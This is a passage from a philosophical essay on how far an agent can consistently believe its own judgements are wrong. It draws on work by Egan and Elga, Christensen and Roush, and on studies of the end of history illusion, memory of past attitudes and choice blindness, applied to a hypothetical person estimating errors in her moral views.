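Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, call a faculty unreliable if it doesn't track the truth particularly well, and anti-reliable if it tends to go positively wrong. A compass whose needle swings at random is unreliable, and a traveller should ignore it. A compass that always points south is anti-reliable, but a traveller who knows this can reverse the reading and use it as well as a good one.

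If Ruth were right about only half of yes-or-no moral questions, her answers would be no more reliable than coin tosses. If she learned that she was right about only 20% of them, she should reverse every answer and could then expect to be right about 80%.

According to *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, unreliable people are common but their opinions are uninformative, and anti-reliable people, whose opinions would be informative, are extremely rare. Ruth therefore has little reason to doubt her view of animals just because a tyrant shares it. Still, a simple bias can make someone anti-reliable on a narrow set of questions. A slaveholder who answers "no" whenever he is asked whether he owes anything to the people he enslaves will be wrong nearly every time, because the correct answer is nearly always "yes".

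### How much error an agent can ascribe to itself

*Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen, 2007) discusses Egan and Elga's example of a geologist, Professor X, who studies the record of a Professor Z and concludes that Z's beliefs about geology are highly inaccurate. Then she finds out that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga think she should change her geological opinions until her conclusion about Z is no longer true of her. She can't keep them all and also believe that most of them are false.

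The reason is easiest to see with a single yes-or-no claim, q. Suppose an agent's credence in q is p, which is more than 0.5, so it favours q. If the agent knows this, it knows that the side it favours is false exactly when q is false. By the laws of probability, its credence that q is false is 1 − p, which is less than 0.5. It could raise this above 0.5 only by lowering p below 0.5, but then it would favour the other side, and the same reasoning would apply.

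An agent that isn't certain of its own credences can doubt its judgement slightly more. If it gives probability d to being mistaken about which side it favours, the probability it gives to being wrong about q can't exceed 1 − p + d. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.02, the maximum is 0.42.

The limit is tighter for confident agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes someone who is more than 99% confident of a claim and also at least 5% confident that she is highly confident and wrong. If she knows her own credence, these two figures contradict each other, even though her doubt sounds like ordinary modesty.

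With many claims, the limit applies to the average. An agent with 100 yes-or-no opinions can't expect more than 50 of them to be false, but it can think that most of a particular group are probably false. Suppose it has 60% credence in each of three claims. It thinks there is a 40% chance that all three are true, and a 20% chance for each of the three ways in which exactly two could be false. Each claim then has a 40% chance of being false, which matches the agent's 60% credence in it, but there is a 60% chance that two of the three are false.

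Unlike Egan's argument against expressivism, this one applies to realists too, since it relies only on the laws of probability and the agent's knowledge of its own credences. It limits only what an agent can consistently think about its errors, which can still be of any size. If Caligula is certain that he ought to torture people, consistency requires him to give no credence to being wrong about that.

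An older version of the puzzle uses plain beliefs. Earl Conee imagined a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state if and only if their brains are not in that state. A neurologist who has seen it work many times puts it on. If she believes her brain is in the state, she has reason to think it isn't, and if she doesn't believe it, she has reason to think it is. Conee thought she could suspend judgement. Roy Sorensen replied that she shouldn't accept that the device works on her, however strong the evidence.

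Raleigh argues in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* that refusing to accept the evidence doesn't always help, because a person can sometimes work out by thought alone that she is in such a position. His example is the thought "I am not in this total current mental state", where "this" refers to everything in the thinker's mind, including the thought itself. The thought is false whenever someone believes it. Ordinary moral opinions don't refer to themselves in this way, so an agent can usually escape the contradiction by changing its mind.

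### What the limit leaves open

The 50% limit applies only to yes-or-no claims. Like the prioritarian in the earlier example, an agent with many rival answers can be almost certain that its favourite is wrong. With n answers, the favourite's chance of being false can be as high as 1 − 1/n, which is 67% for three theories of ethics.

An agent can also expect a large error without knowing its direction. Suppose Ruth gives 50% credence to an animal weight of 0 and 50% to 0.6. Her average estimate is 0.3, and she is certain that it is wrong by 0.3. She doesn't know which way to correct it, which fits the earlier argument that the direction of revisions is unpredictable.

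Ruth can believe that she was badly wrong in the past, for example that at 20 she had false opinions on 80 of 100 yes-or-no moral questions. But she can't expect more than 50 of her present opinions on those questions to be false, so she must have changed her mind about at least 30. If she has changed only ten, at least 70 of her present opinions are false by her own account, and she must either give up more of them or conclude that she was right more often at 20.

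The limit also doesn't apply to motivations. A woman may be 95% confident that she should visit her sick uncle and 95% confident that she will most want to stay at home. She can even treat her desires as anti-reliable. If she knows that she always wants to side with whoever flatters her, and that flatterers are usually in the wrong, she can use the desire as a sign of which side to oppose. Her credences about what matters are consistent, even though her desires conflict with them.

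### Self-Respect

A related principle concerns how an agent should regard its credences, whatever they happen to be. Christensen calls it Self-Respect:

P(q | P(q) = x) = x

Here P(q) is the agent's credence in q, and the vertical bar means "supposing that". In words, if I suppose that my credence in a claim is now x, my credence in it on that supposition should be x. This is the same-time version of van Fraassen's reflection principle. An agent that violates it thinks some of its present credences are too high or too low, which raises the question of why it doesn't change them.

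Yet ordinary self-doubt seems to require this. Suppose a doctor is 90% confident that her patient has an embolism when a colleague points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She may think that if she is now 90% confident, the sensible figure is closer to 70%.

Christensen's own counterexample concerns the belief that one is the Messiah, which far more people hold than could be right. Psychologists might persuade him that he, like most people in his culture, probably has a credence of about 0.0001 in being the Messiah. Even supposing that he does, he should think the chance is less than one in a million. Similarly, if everyone had a credence of 0.001 that their own suffering matters more than anybody else's, at most one person in the world could be right, so nobody should think that 0.001 is the right credence to have.

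The principle follows from the laws of probability if the agent knows its own credences perfectly. If an agent has a credence of 0.9 in q and is certain that it does, then conditioning on that fact changes nothing, and its credence in q stays at 0.9. But Christensen doubts that such certainty is rational. People make mistakes about their own degrees of confidence, and even an ideally rational agent would need evidence that it never makes such mistakes. That evidence could hardly justify complete certainty.

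Defenders of Self-Respect also point out that if someone violates it, a bookmaker who knows her credences can offer her bets that she thinks are fair but that together are bound to lose her money. Christensen replies that, unlike the bets in the standard argument for obeying the laws of probability, these bets wouldn't lose money in every logically possible situation. The bookmaker profits because he knows what her credences actually are, and she isn't certain of them.

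### Objections to the ban on self-ascribed error

Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, rejects a general ban on believing that one is an anti-expert, someone whose beliefs in some area tend to be false. He argues that this belief can sometimes make real people more rational. Egan and Elga's proof assumes that a person has coherent credences and knows them well, but real people often meet neither condition. For example, a man who can't stop believing he is an excellent driver may do better if he also believes he is wrong about this and so takes the bus.

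In *Second Guessing*, Roush objects that an agent which can't admit to being unreliable can't learn from evidence that it is. She compares the agent's position to that of Meno, who had to admit to Socrates that he didn't know something before he could find it out. Her entry on self-doubt in the encyclopedia presents the objection as a choice between three bad options. An agent with evidence of its own unreliability can accept that it is unreliable and become incoherent, revise its beliefs without being able to give the reason, or ignore the evidence.

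Roush illustrates this with Egan and Elga's example of a teacher whose memory is failing. He is 99% confident that a student's name is Sarah before he takes his failing memory into account, and 90% confident after. If he then hears someone call her Kate, he will doubt "Sarah" much more in the second case. For example, if hearing "Kate" is ten times as likely when her name isn't Sarah, his confidence falls from 99% to 91% in the first case and from 90% to 47% in the second. Roush objects that this describes what happens after he has lowered his confidence to 90%, but doesn't explain why the news about his memory should lower it.

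Egan and Elga can answer that the teacher's past mistakes are evidence about the beliefs he still holds from that time. When he learns that his memory has been poor, he lowers his confidence, so he never has to be 99% sure of the name while thinking himself unreliable about it. Roush thinks that if the teacher blames only his past self, he has no reason to revise his present belief. This seems too strong, since his present belief came from his past self. But an agent still needs a way to represent its reasoning from the old confidence level to the new one, which Roush's proposal provides.

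### Roush's recalibration rule

Roush distinguishes an agent's credence in a claim q from PR(q | P(q) = x), the objective probability that q is true when the agent's credence in it is x. Psychologists estimate this probability by collecting judgements people made with a given level of confidence and calculating what fraction were right. They often find that very confident people, such as eyewitnesses, are overconfident.

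Her rule for updating is

P_new(q) = P_old(q | P_old(q) = x and PR(q | P_old(q) = x) = y) = y.

An agent that learns that its credence in a claim is x, and that similar claims are true with probability y when it has that credence, should change its credence to y. Suppose an agent is 95% confident in a judgement, and 140 of the 200 similar judgements it made earlier with the same confidence were right. It should lower its confidence to 140/200, or 70%, which raises the chance it gives to being wrong from 5% to 30%.

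The rule can also raise confidence. If 80% of the judgements the agent made with 60% confidence were right, it should move from 60% to 80%. The rule also handles both kinds of bad news that Egan and Elga describe. If half the agent's confident judgements were right, it should move to 50% and favour neither side. If only 20% were right, it should move to 20% and so reverse its view.

Roush derives the rule from David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which our credence in a claim should match what we take its objective chance to be. An agent that is 95% confident of q but thinks q's objective probability is 70% violates this principle. As long as it isn't absolutely certain what its own credence is, though, it doesn't violate the laws of probability, which leave open how credences relate to objective chances. So it can notice the mismatch and lower its confidence to 70%. That puts it back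 within Egan and Elga's limit, with a 30% chance of being wrong.

If the agent is unsure about its record, it can average the possible figures, weighting each by its credence. With 50% credence that 70% is the right figure and 50% credence that it was well calibrated at 95%, it should move to 82.5%.

Roush argues that an agent can doubt its own judgement without doubting each new estimate forever, because each round of doubt needs its own evidence. Suppose the agent has corrected its confidence from 95% to 70%. To recalibrate the 70%, it would need a record of past cases in which it made that same correction. It may have only three of those, or none, and it should stop when the evidence runs out.

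### The missing answer key

In the example, somebody knew which 140 of the 200 judgements were right. Ruth has no such answer key for her moral judgements.

Suppose Ruth finds 200 yes-or-no moral judgements in the diaries she kept in her thirties, all of them very confident. She still agrees with 140. It is tempting to conclude that she was right 70% of the time and to lower her present confidence to match. But she has measured only how often her two selves agree, and that is compatible with very different amounts of error:

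| How the errors are related | Ruth's present answers that are right | Her earlier answers that were right | Answers on which she agrees with her earlier self |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is never wrong now | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Unrelated errors, both selves mostly right | 90% | 75% | 70% |
| Unrelated errors, both selves mostly wrong | 10% | 25% | 70% |
| Both wrong about the same 60 questions, and she is right about the rest now | 70% | 40% | 70% |

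On yes-or-no questions, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. In the second row, they agree 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70 of the time. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives the third row, where they agree equally often. Because of the limit on self-ascribed error, Ruth can't consistently believe that she is in the third row, but that is no evidence that she isn't.

The last row is more worrying because it could easily describe her. If she grew up thinking that fish don't matter and still thinks so, she will mark as correct every old judgement that relied on that belief.

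Ruth could instead wait ten years and let her 78-year-old self grade her present judgements. Elga calls an adviser a "guru" if I defer completely to her judgement, believing what I expect she would believe if she also had my extra evidence. Ruth could treat her later self as a guru on animals, allowing for anything she will have forgotten by then. But she would already have to trust her later self's moral judgement, which may have the same bias about fish that she has now.

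Ruth would be reasoning in a circle if she used her own values to certify those same values. Philosophers illustrate this with a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable. He counts each of his diagnoses as correct because he is confident of it, then decides that his perfect record outweighs the evidence against him. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz have proposed a rule that would stop him by requiring him to take his suspected unreliability into account in every diagnosis he checks. Roush points out that the rule's effect is less clear for a doctor who starts with no evidence either way. Ruth is more like this second doctor when it comes to her most basic values.

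Asking other people can be circular too. If Ruth defers to people who share most of her outlook, as Elga expects, and takes their agreement as confirmation, she will become more confident without having tested anything.

### Higher-order evidence

The doctor's lack of sleep is higher-order evidence, meaning that it bears on how reliable her judgement is, not on what is wrong with the patient. A well-rested doctor who reached the same diagnosis from the same tests would have no such reason to doubt it.

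Philosophers disagree about how far evidence that a person's reasoning may be impaired should change her mind, especially if she has in fact reasoned well. Suppose a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport, then notices that she is flying at 10,500 feet, where a lack of oxygen (hypoxia) can impair people's reasoning without their realising it. In fact her oxygen is fine and her calculation is correct. Christensen thinks she should still become less confident about the fuel. Brian Weatherson argues that she should go on believing what her instruments support, because a rule of good reasoning still applies to someone who has evidence that she broke it.

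On Weatherson's view, the pilot could be confident that she has enough fuel while doubting that her evidence supports this. Horowitz objects that she would then have to attribute her true belief to luck. After enough of these episodes, she could claim a good track record and conclude that she is reliable, like the doctor who graded himself.

Treating oneself purely as an instrument ignores how well one has reasoned in a particular case. Suppose Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton has understood it correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. If each becomes 60% confident in their own conclusion, Anton's better reasoning makes no difference to his confidence. Sliwa and Horowitz would have both of them become 60% confident in Anton's conclusion, because the evidence supports it. Roush replies that Ana can't follow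 this advice, because she doesn't know that she is the one who made the mistake. An agent estimating the error in its values is in Ana's position, since it can't tell from the inside whether it has weighed the moral considerations correctly.

Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, examines why this kind of self-doubt is hard to fit into Bayesian theory. In her example, a pilot already has a view before take-off about how likely she is to have enough fuel given certain gauge readings. The later state of her brain doesn't change what those readings show about the fuel, so if she simply updates on everything she learns, she should ignore the warning about hypoxia.

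She could avoid this by treating her reasoning as she would treat a thermometer. Suppose her credence in a claim was p before she reasoned about it, and her reasoning gives the right answer with probability r, whichever answer is right. If it comes out in favour of the claim, her new credence should be

pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)].

When r is 0.5, this is just p, so the reasoning has no effect and she goes back to what she thought before. If she began at 0.8, she returns to 0.8 and not to 0.5. When r is 0.7, someone who began at 0.5 should move to 0.7, but someone who began at 0.2 should move only to about 0.37. (Roush's 70% is a different quantity, the share of confident conclusions that were right, so it already allows for the starting point.)

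Schoenfield argues that this approach fails if the pilot's doubt is about what it is rational to believe. To end up undecided after the warning, she must have begun undecided about whether the gauge readings support the conclusion that she has enough fuel. But then she should also have begun undecided about whether she has enough fuel, given those readings. In that case the readings alone don't support either answer, and she would be wrong to conclude that they do. This problem arises because the theory uses a single notion of rationality both for what the instrument measures and for the rules about how to use it.

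Schoenfield's proposed solution distinguishes the credence a person would report immediately from the one she would reach after careful reflection. In forming her immediate credence, the person defers to careful reflection as she would to an expert, but she stops deferring when she learns that something has impaired her reflection. Schoenfield presents this as a description of what she herself does when she abandons a belief for such reasons, not as a theory of ideally rational agents.

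Her formula also leaves open how far back to go when the judgement is about values. The pilot had a credence of 0.5 before she read her gauges, so she can return to that. If Ruth learns that her reflection about animals is no better than chance, she should go back to the weight she gave them before she reflected, perhaps 0.1. But she got that weight from her upbringing, which she has just as much reason to doubt. If she also sets aside what her upbringing taught her, and everything before it, she reaches the point where, Vavova argued, we no longer have any grounds for doubt. She has to stop before that point, and her estimate of her own error will depend on where she stops.

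### What can stand in for an answer key

Ruth can still check the factual claims that many of her moral judgements depend on. She may have approved of a fishing method because she thought it killed the fish instantly, or opposed a benefit because she thought it would discourage people from working. Suppose 80 of her 200 diary judgements each relied on a factual claim that researchers have since tested. She was 95% confident of each claim, and 56 were true. She therefore has a track record for claims of this kind, and should lower her confidence in them from 95% to 70%.

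This affects her moral conclusions as well. Suppose a conclusion needs both a factual claim and a moral principle, the two are independent, and she is 90% confident in the principle. Recalibrating the factual claim should then lower her confidence that both are true from about 86% to 63%. The probability that the conclusion is right may be higher, because a conclusion can be right even if one of the reasons for it is false. She also hasn't checked the 90%. To adjust it using her factual record, she would have to assume that she is about as overconfident about morality as about fish, but calibration varies a good deal with the subject and the circumstances.

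She can also test her reasoning. Logicians can agree on whether an argument is valid without agreeing on its conclusion, so a friend could give her a mixture of sound and faulty arguments about animals. Suppose she spots 90% of the faults in arguments against her view but only 60% in arguments for it. She is then missing four times as many faults on her own side, and should trust her case for her view less than she did.

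A third check is to hide a detail that nearly everyone agrees is irrelevant. Ruth could judge 100 disputes without knowing which person in each is her relative, then judge them again with the names restored. If her verdict changes in 20 disputes, at least 20 of her 200 verdicts are wrong, assuming the names shouldn't matter. Someone who thinks we owe more to our relatives may reject that assumption, even for disputes, and would need a different test.

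One of her remaining 120 diary judgements is that breaking a promise to a dying friend is wrong even if nobody ever finds out. She made no factual mistake about the promise, her reasoning has no gaps, and she would say the same about a stranger, so she is as confident after these checks as she was before.

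## How well people predict changes in their values

Ruth can't directly check whether her moral judgements are correct, but she can check her predictions about how they will change. She can write down how much weight she expects to give animals in ten years, then compare that with the weight she gives them when the time comes. From this she will learn how well she predicts her own revisions, which matters if she wants to use the revisions she expects as a guide to her present uncertainty.

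### The end of history illusion

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson argue that people of all ages know they have changed a lot but expect to change little from now on. They studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, nearly all recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness.

In the values study, 2,717 adults rated the personal importance of ten values from Schwartz's scheme, including security, success and hedonism. Each person then rated the same values again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years. The researchers measured change as the difference between a person's two sets of ratings, ignoring direction. They compared predictions and reports about the same decade of life, such as how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 and how much 40-year-olds said they had changed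 since 30.

The predicted changes were smaller than the reported ones. The gap narrowed with age but persisted among the oldest participants. It was much larger for values (standardised coefficient of 0.46) than for personality (0.14) or for preferences such as favourite foods (0.19).

People might predict less change than they report because they exaggerate how much they have changed. To test this, Quoidbach and colleagues used MIDUS, a long-running American panel in which 3,808 adults had answered a personality questionnaire twice, about ten years apart. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.52, where a higher figure means less change. In the French sample, the correlation between current and remembered personality was 0.51, and between current and predicted personality it was 0.65. People therefore reported about as much change as really happens, but predicted too little.

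With this type of correlation, r, the average squared change is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the ratings, or 0.96 times the variance for actual change and 0.70 times for predicted change. The typical change is the square root of the average squared change, so people predicted a typical change about 15% smaller than the one in the panel.

This check covered only personality. The researchers had no such figures for values, where the gap was largest. The two samples also answered different questionnaires. The panel members answered theirs twice, a decade apart, while the French participants gave their current and predicted answers in one sitting. The panel's ten-year correlation was 0.48 below 1. If answers to its questionnaire had a correlation of 0.87 over two weeks, temporary noise would account for 0.13 of that shortfall. The remaining 0.35 would equal the shortfall that people predicted.

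### Average change and size of change

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected that the paper confuses how much people expect their values to change with the difference between their current rating and their best single forecast. Suppose a man rates the importance of tradition at 5. He is sure his rating will move by 2 points over the next decade, but he thinks it is as likely to rise as to fall. If a researcher asks him for a single forecast, he can sensibly answer 5, the average of 3 and 7. The researcher then records a predicted change of 0, although the man expects a change of 2. If he thought a rise three times as likely as a fall, his average would be 6 and the researcher would record a change of 1.

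Ten years later the man knows which way he went, and if his memory is good he reports a change of 2. So people who know exactly how much they will change, and later remember it perfectly, could still produce the gap that Quoidbach and colleagues found. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), a post on a blog about statistics in psychology, supports Ellenberg. It reports that commenters on Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the data sets that allowed it and found that the illusion largely disappeared. This evidence is informal, and the post's author still thinks a smaller effect is plausible.

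The objection assumes that people answer with an average. Someone who instead gives the most likely outcome would say 7 if she thought a rise even slightly more likely than a fall, and the researcher would record the full change of 2. The instructions were to answer as one expected to in ten years, which could mean either the average or the most likely outcome.

A similar problem affects the preferences study, in which 7,130 people said whether their best friend and their favourite music, food, holiday and hobby had changed or would change. Someone who sees a 40% chance of change in each of the five should expect two changes, but may answer "the same" five times because each is more likely to stay the same. The researchers had offered four answers, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", and then merged them into two. When they used all four, the effect fell from 0.19 to 0.06.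 We would expect such a drop if many people who leaned towards "the same" were far from sure.

The researchers considered that people might expect to change without knowing how, so they asked another 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years, or how much they thought they would over the next ten. Rises and falls can't cancel out in these answers. People again predicted less change than people ten years older reported.

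This is the paper's best answer to Ellenberg, but it doesn't settle the matter. Someone who doesn't know which way she will change may picture a single future self much like her present one and report little change, so the averaging problem returns. Changing "as a person" could also mean getting married or falling ill, with no change in values. And the researchers didn't follow these people to see how much they changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, accepts that the follow-up deals with part of the problem, but points out that the values study had the same two weaknesses, unreliable memory and unknown direction, and that the researchers addressed neither there.

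Quoidbach and colleagues also tried to show that the illusion costs people money. In an online study of 170 adults, one group said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years. Another group said they would pay an average of $80 to see a concert this week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago. Jarrett replies that people in the second group may have seen the band many times since, or disliked its later albums, and so may have changed their minds about the band without changing as people.

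### The dispute over life satisfaction

A better test compares people's forecasts with how they later changed. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, did this with 2,390 members of the MIDUS panel, who rated their lives from 0 to 10 in three surveys about nine years apart. In the second survey, they also predicted their rating in ten years. Ignoring the direction of change, 37.7% predicted the right amount, 26.4% too much and 35.9% too little. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people don't have the illusion because 64.1% were either accurate or expected too much change, but 73.6% were either accurate or expected too little.

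Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that Harris and Busseri had relied on averages across the whole sample, which stay much the same even when individuals change a lot. They compared this to the lifts in a skyscraper, whose average height hardly varies although every lift keeps moving. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that they had looked at individuals too, and that the disagreement was really about whether to count the direction of change or only its size.

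Suppose two people rate their lives at 7, and both predict 8. One ends at 9 and the other at 5. They predicted an average rise of 1 and the actual average was 0, so they expected too much improvement. They also predicted changes of size 1 when the actual changes had size 2, so they expected too little change. The survey shows the same combination:

| Change in life satisfaction (0–10 scale) | Predicted | Actual |
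|---|---|---|
| Average, counting direction | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Average size, ignoring direction | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Root mean square size | 1.39 | 1.46 |

The bottom row can be calculated from the averages, standard deviations and correlations that Harris and Busseri published. It gives more weight to large changes, and by that measure people underestimated the size of their changes by 5%, compared with 15% in the row above. People in their forties, fifties and sixties expected changes that were too small, but those in their thirties and over seventy did not. People under sixty tended to expect too much improvement, and those in their seventies too much decline.

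Both sides compared single forecasts with actual changes, so Ellenberg's objection applies here too. In principle, people who gave a cautious average would predict smaller changes than they later experienced. But a sensible average should be at least as accurate as assuming no change, and these forecasts were worse. People's ratings nine years later had a correlation of 0.52 with their original ratings but only 0.36 with their forecasts. By the same kind of calculation, the forecasts were typically off by about 1.8 points, while predicting no change for everyone would have been off by about 1.5. When one person predicted a rise one point larger than another did, the first person's actual change was only about 0.2 points larger on average.

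These people slightly underestimated how much their values would change, and they were far too confident in the particular changes they predicted.

### Following the same people's values

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) compared people's predictions of their values with the values they later reported. It followed 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. Both groups rated the ten Schwartz values on a nine-point scale, predicted their later ratings, and then rated the values again. They did the same for personality, and the graduating students also did so for scores on a short quiz.

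In both groups, values changed more than the students predicted. Across all six measures, actual change exceeded predicted change by an average of 0.72 standard deviations. The students also remembered less change than had occurred, so the reports of past change in the French study may not be a reliable baseline.

The students also predicted more improvement than they experienced. Molouki and colleagues counted a rise in a value's importance as an improvement, because a separate sample of 100 people said they would be pleased by such a rise for nine of the ten values. This is an awkward measure of progress, since a student who raises all her ratings by one point has the same priorities as before.

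The researchers think people underestimate change mainly because they neglect the possibility of decline. On a personality measure that ran from 0 to 100, students whose scores later fell by an average of 12.25 points had predicted a rise of 3.62, an error of about 16 points. Those whose scores later rose by an average of 13.07 had predicted a rise of 7.73, an error of about 5. But this pattern could appear even if people had no particular tendency to neglect decline. The whole sample predicted an average rise of about 5.7 points, and the average actual change was close to zero. If every student had predicted a rise of 5.7, those who declined would have been wrong by about 18 points and those who improved by about 7.

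Noise probably explains part of the underestimate. Students predicted too little change on a five-question personality scale, but not on a ten-question one. In a separate sample, the correlation between answers given two weeks apart was 0.80 for the short scale and 0.92 for the long one. The values questionnaire had only one question for each value, so its reliability may have been closer to the short scale's. If so, some of what looks like unexpected change in values was inconsistent answering, which the students had no reason to predict.

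The samples also limit what an older person can infer. The students were 22 on average, and one group was leaving college. Ruth may learn little from four months of their lives about the decade between 68 and 78.

### Other countries and other people

*Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion* (Haas and Omura, 2021) compared Americans with Japanese people. Both groups reported more past change than they predicted for the future, but the gap was larger among Americans. For life satisfaction, measured from 0 to 10, the gap was 0.34 points in the United States and 0.16 in Japan. For personality, measured on a seven-point scale, it was 0.16 in the United States and 0.05 in Japan. Americans' higher self-esteem accounted for part of the difference, which fits a suggestion in the French study that people resist the idea of changing because they already think well of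 themselves.

Haas and Omura didn't measure actual change, so the smaller Japanese gap could come from better forecasts or from different memories. On average across life satisfaction, family, work, money and health, Americans expected to be 0.20 points better off in ten years, while Japanese people expected to be 0.34 points worse off. An agent that lowered forecasts to correct for American optimism could make them less accurate for Japanese people.

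Other studies have found the illusion in people's preferences and in the motives of public servants, but Quoidbach and colleagues acknowledge that many studies of the subject have relied on people's memories or on reports by their peers. The studies that do measure change are also not fully independent. The MIDUS panel supplied data for the personality check in the original paper, both sides of the dispute over life satisfaction, and the American half of Haas and Omura's first study.

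People may also misjudge how much others change. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026), Amanda Wright and colleagues asked 887 American adults to estimate how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, then compared the answers with data from eight long-running panels. According to the news site Silicon Canals, people underestimated the change in all five main personality traits in the study's main comparison, but more often overestimated the change in life satisfaction and self-esteem. They were estimating population averages, not their own futures. Even so, the result suggests that a correction that works for personality may not work for values.

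### How large a correction to make

The evidence supports a large correction to forecasts of direction. In the life satisfaction survey, forecasts would have been most accurate if people had predicted only about a fifth as much change. If Ruth expects the weight she gives animals to rise from 0.3 to 0.4 over ten years, the same discount would reduce her forecast to about 0.32. This figure is tentative because nobody has calculated the discount for values. She may also be justified in more confidence if she has a specific reason to expect a change, such as a course she is about to take.

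The case for correcting predictions of the size of change is weaker. Actual change exceeded predicted change by about 17% in the original personality check, and by 18% or 5% in the life satisfaction survey, depending on the average used. On the students' short personality scale, the typical actual change was about 1.8 times the predicted one, but on the longer scale predictions did not clearly fall short. Noise inflates these ratios, and so does the averaging problem if people answered with averages. An agent that has already estimated how far its values will move might therefore increase that estimate by up to a fifth, but the evidence doesn't justify doubling it.

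A percentage correction doesn't help someone who predicts no change, because adding a fifth to zero still gives zero. Most of the people who underestimated how much their life satisfaction would change had predicted no change. Ruth would do better to write down how likely her future weight is to fall in each of several ranges than to forecast a single number. She could then compare the width of her forecast with how much other people her age have changed, making some allowance for inconsistent answers.

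She has already estimated a typical revision of 0.17 over ten years. Adding a fifth would raise it to about 0.21. If she expects the extra movement to come from learning rather than drift, and still expects a typical error of 0.1 afterwards, she should raise her present standard deviation from 0.2 to about 0.23.

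## How well agents know the values they have and had

Ruth's estimates rely on her report that she now gives animals a weight of 0.3 and her memory that she used to give them 0.1. The calculations so far have assumed both figures are correct. Psychologists have compared such reports with outside records and found that people can be badly wrong about what they used to think, and sometimes about what they said a few minutes ago.

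### Memories of past views

In 1973 the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman published an experiment on whether people notice when their opinions change. According to *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, a popular account of the study, they first asked high school students about several social issues, including whether busing children to other schools would help racial integration. A couple of weeks later, students who shared the same view on busing met in groups to discuss it. Each group included someone secretly working with the researchers who argued well for the other side.

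Many students changed their minds. When the researchers asked them to recall their original answers, they remembered views close to their new ones. Those who had favoured busing remembered being much less in favour, and those who had opposed it remembered being less opposed. Students who hadn't taken part in a discussion remembered their answers fairly well.

Gregory Markus (1986) found the same tendency over a much longer period. He used a panel study in which interviewers asked Americans who had finished high school in 1965, and their parents, for their views on several political issues in 1982 and what they had said about the same issues in 1973. On specific issues, the answers they remembered giving were closer to their 1982 views than to their recorded 1973 answers.

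In both studies, people remembered their old views as closer to their present ones than they were, and so underestimated how much they had changed. The college students who predicted their future values in an earlier study made the same mistake when they looked back.

These comparisons assume the earlier answer accurately recorded what the person thought, which is questionable. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) mention Philip Converse's 1964 finding that some people's answers to some survey questions varied almost randomly over time. Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe a rival view, similar to the settled dispositions model, that most of the variation is measurement error. Suppose a woman's settled position on an issue is 5 out of 7, but she answered 3 in 1973 because of something she had just read. If she says in 1982 that she used to be at 5, her recollection doesn't match the record but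 is correct about her settled view.

Noise of this kind could explain part of Markus's result, since a passing mood in 1982 would affect both a person's current answer and their memory of the old one. It explains the busing experiment less well, because the students who had no discussion gave equally noisy answers at the start but remembered them better.

### Estimating error from remembered changes

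Suppose Ruth's memory moves each of her old views a third of the way towards her present one. If she remembers a weight of 0.1 and now has 0.3, her old weight was really 0. The weight has changed by 0.3, not the 0.2 she remembers, so at least one of the two weights is wrong by at least 0.15 instead of 0.1.

When she forecast a 50% chance of another revision of 0.2 within ten years, her present standard deviation had to be at least 0.14. If she instead bases the forecast on the real change of 0.3, the minimum rises to 0.21.

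Ruth may also have forgotten some changes completely. She remembers none from her fifties, but if she made a correction then, she made one in each of the five decades of her adult life. Laplace's rule would then give a probability of 6/7, or 86%, that she will make another in the next decade, instead of 71%.

A faulty memory can also make the remaining error look larger. Suppose Ruth's last four changes of view were all in the same direction, by 8, 4, 2 and 1. If her changes keep halving, she has only 1 left to correct. Just before each of the four changes, she was 15, 7, 3 and 1 away from her present view. If her memory shrinks older distances more, she might remember only 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of them, which gives 4.5, 3.5, 2.1 and 0.9. The changes would then seem to have been 1.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9. She would see little sign that they were shrinking, and could easily conclude that she had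 much more than 1 left to correct.

A diary would protect Ruth from these mistakes, although one entry can be as noisy as one survey answer. Several entries from the same year would give her a better idea of what she thought at the time.

### Choice blindness

People can also fail to notice that a view isn't the one they have just expressed. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) demonstrated this with a magic trick in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Half rated general principles, such as whether society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated topical issues in Sweden, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

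The researchers lightly glued a paper slip over some of the statements on the survey's first page. When a participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning, while the ratings stayed in place. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that they should be permitted to. The researchers then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

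Participants noticed 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, even counting those who said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. In all, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged which side each person's explanation supported. By their unanimous ratings, 53% of participants argued at least once for the opposite of their original view.

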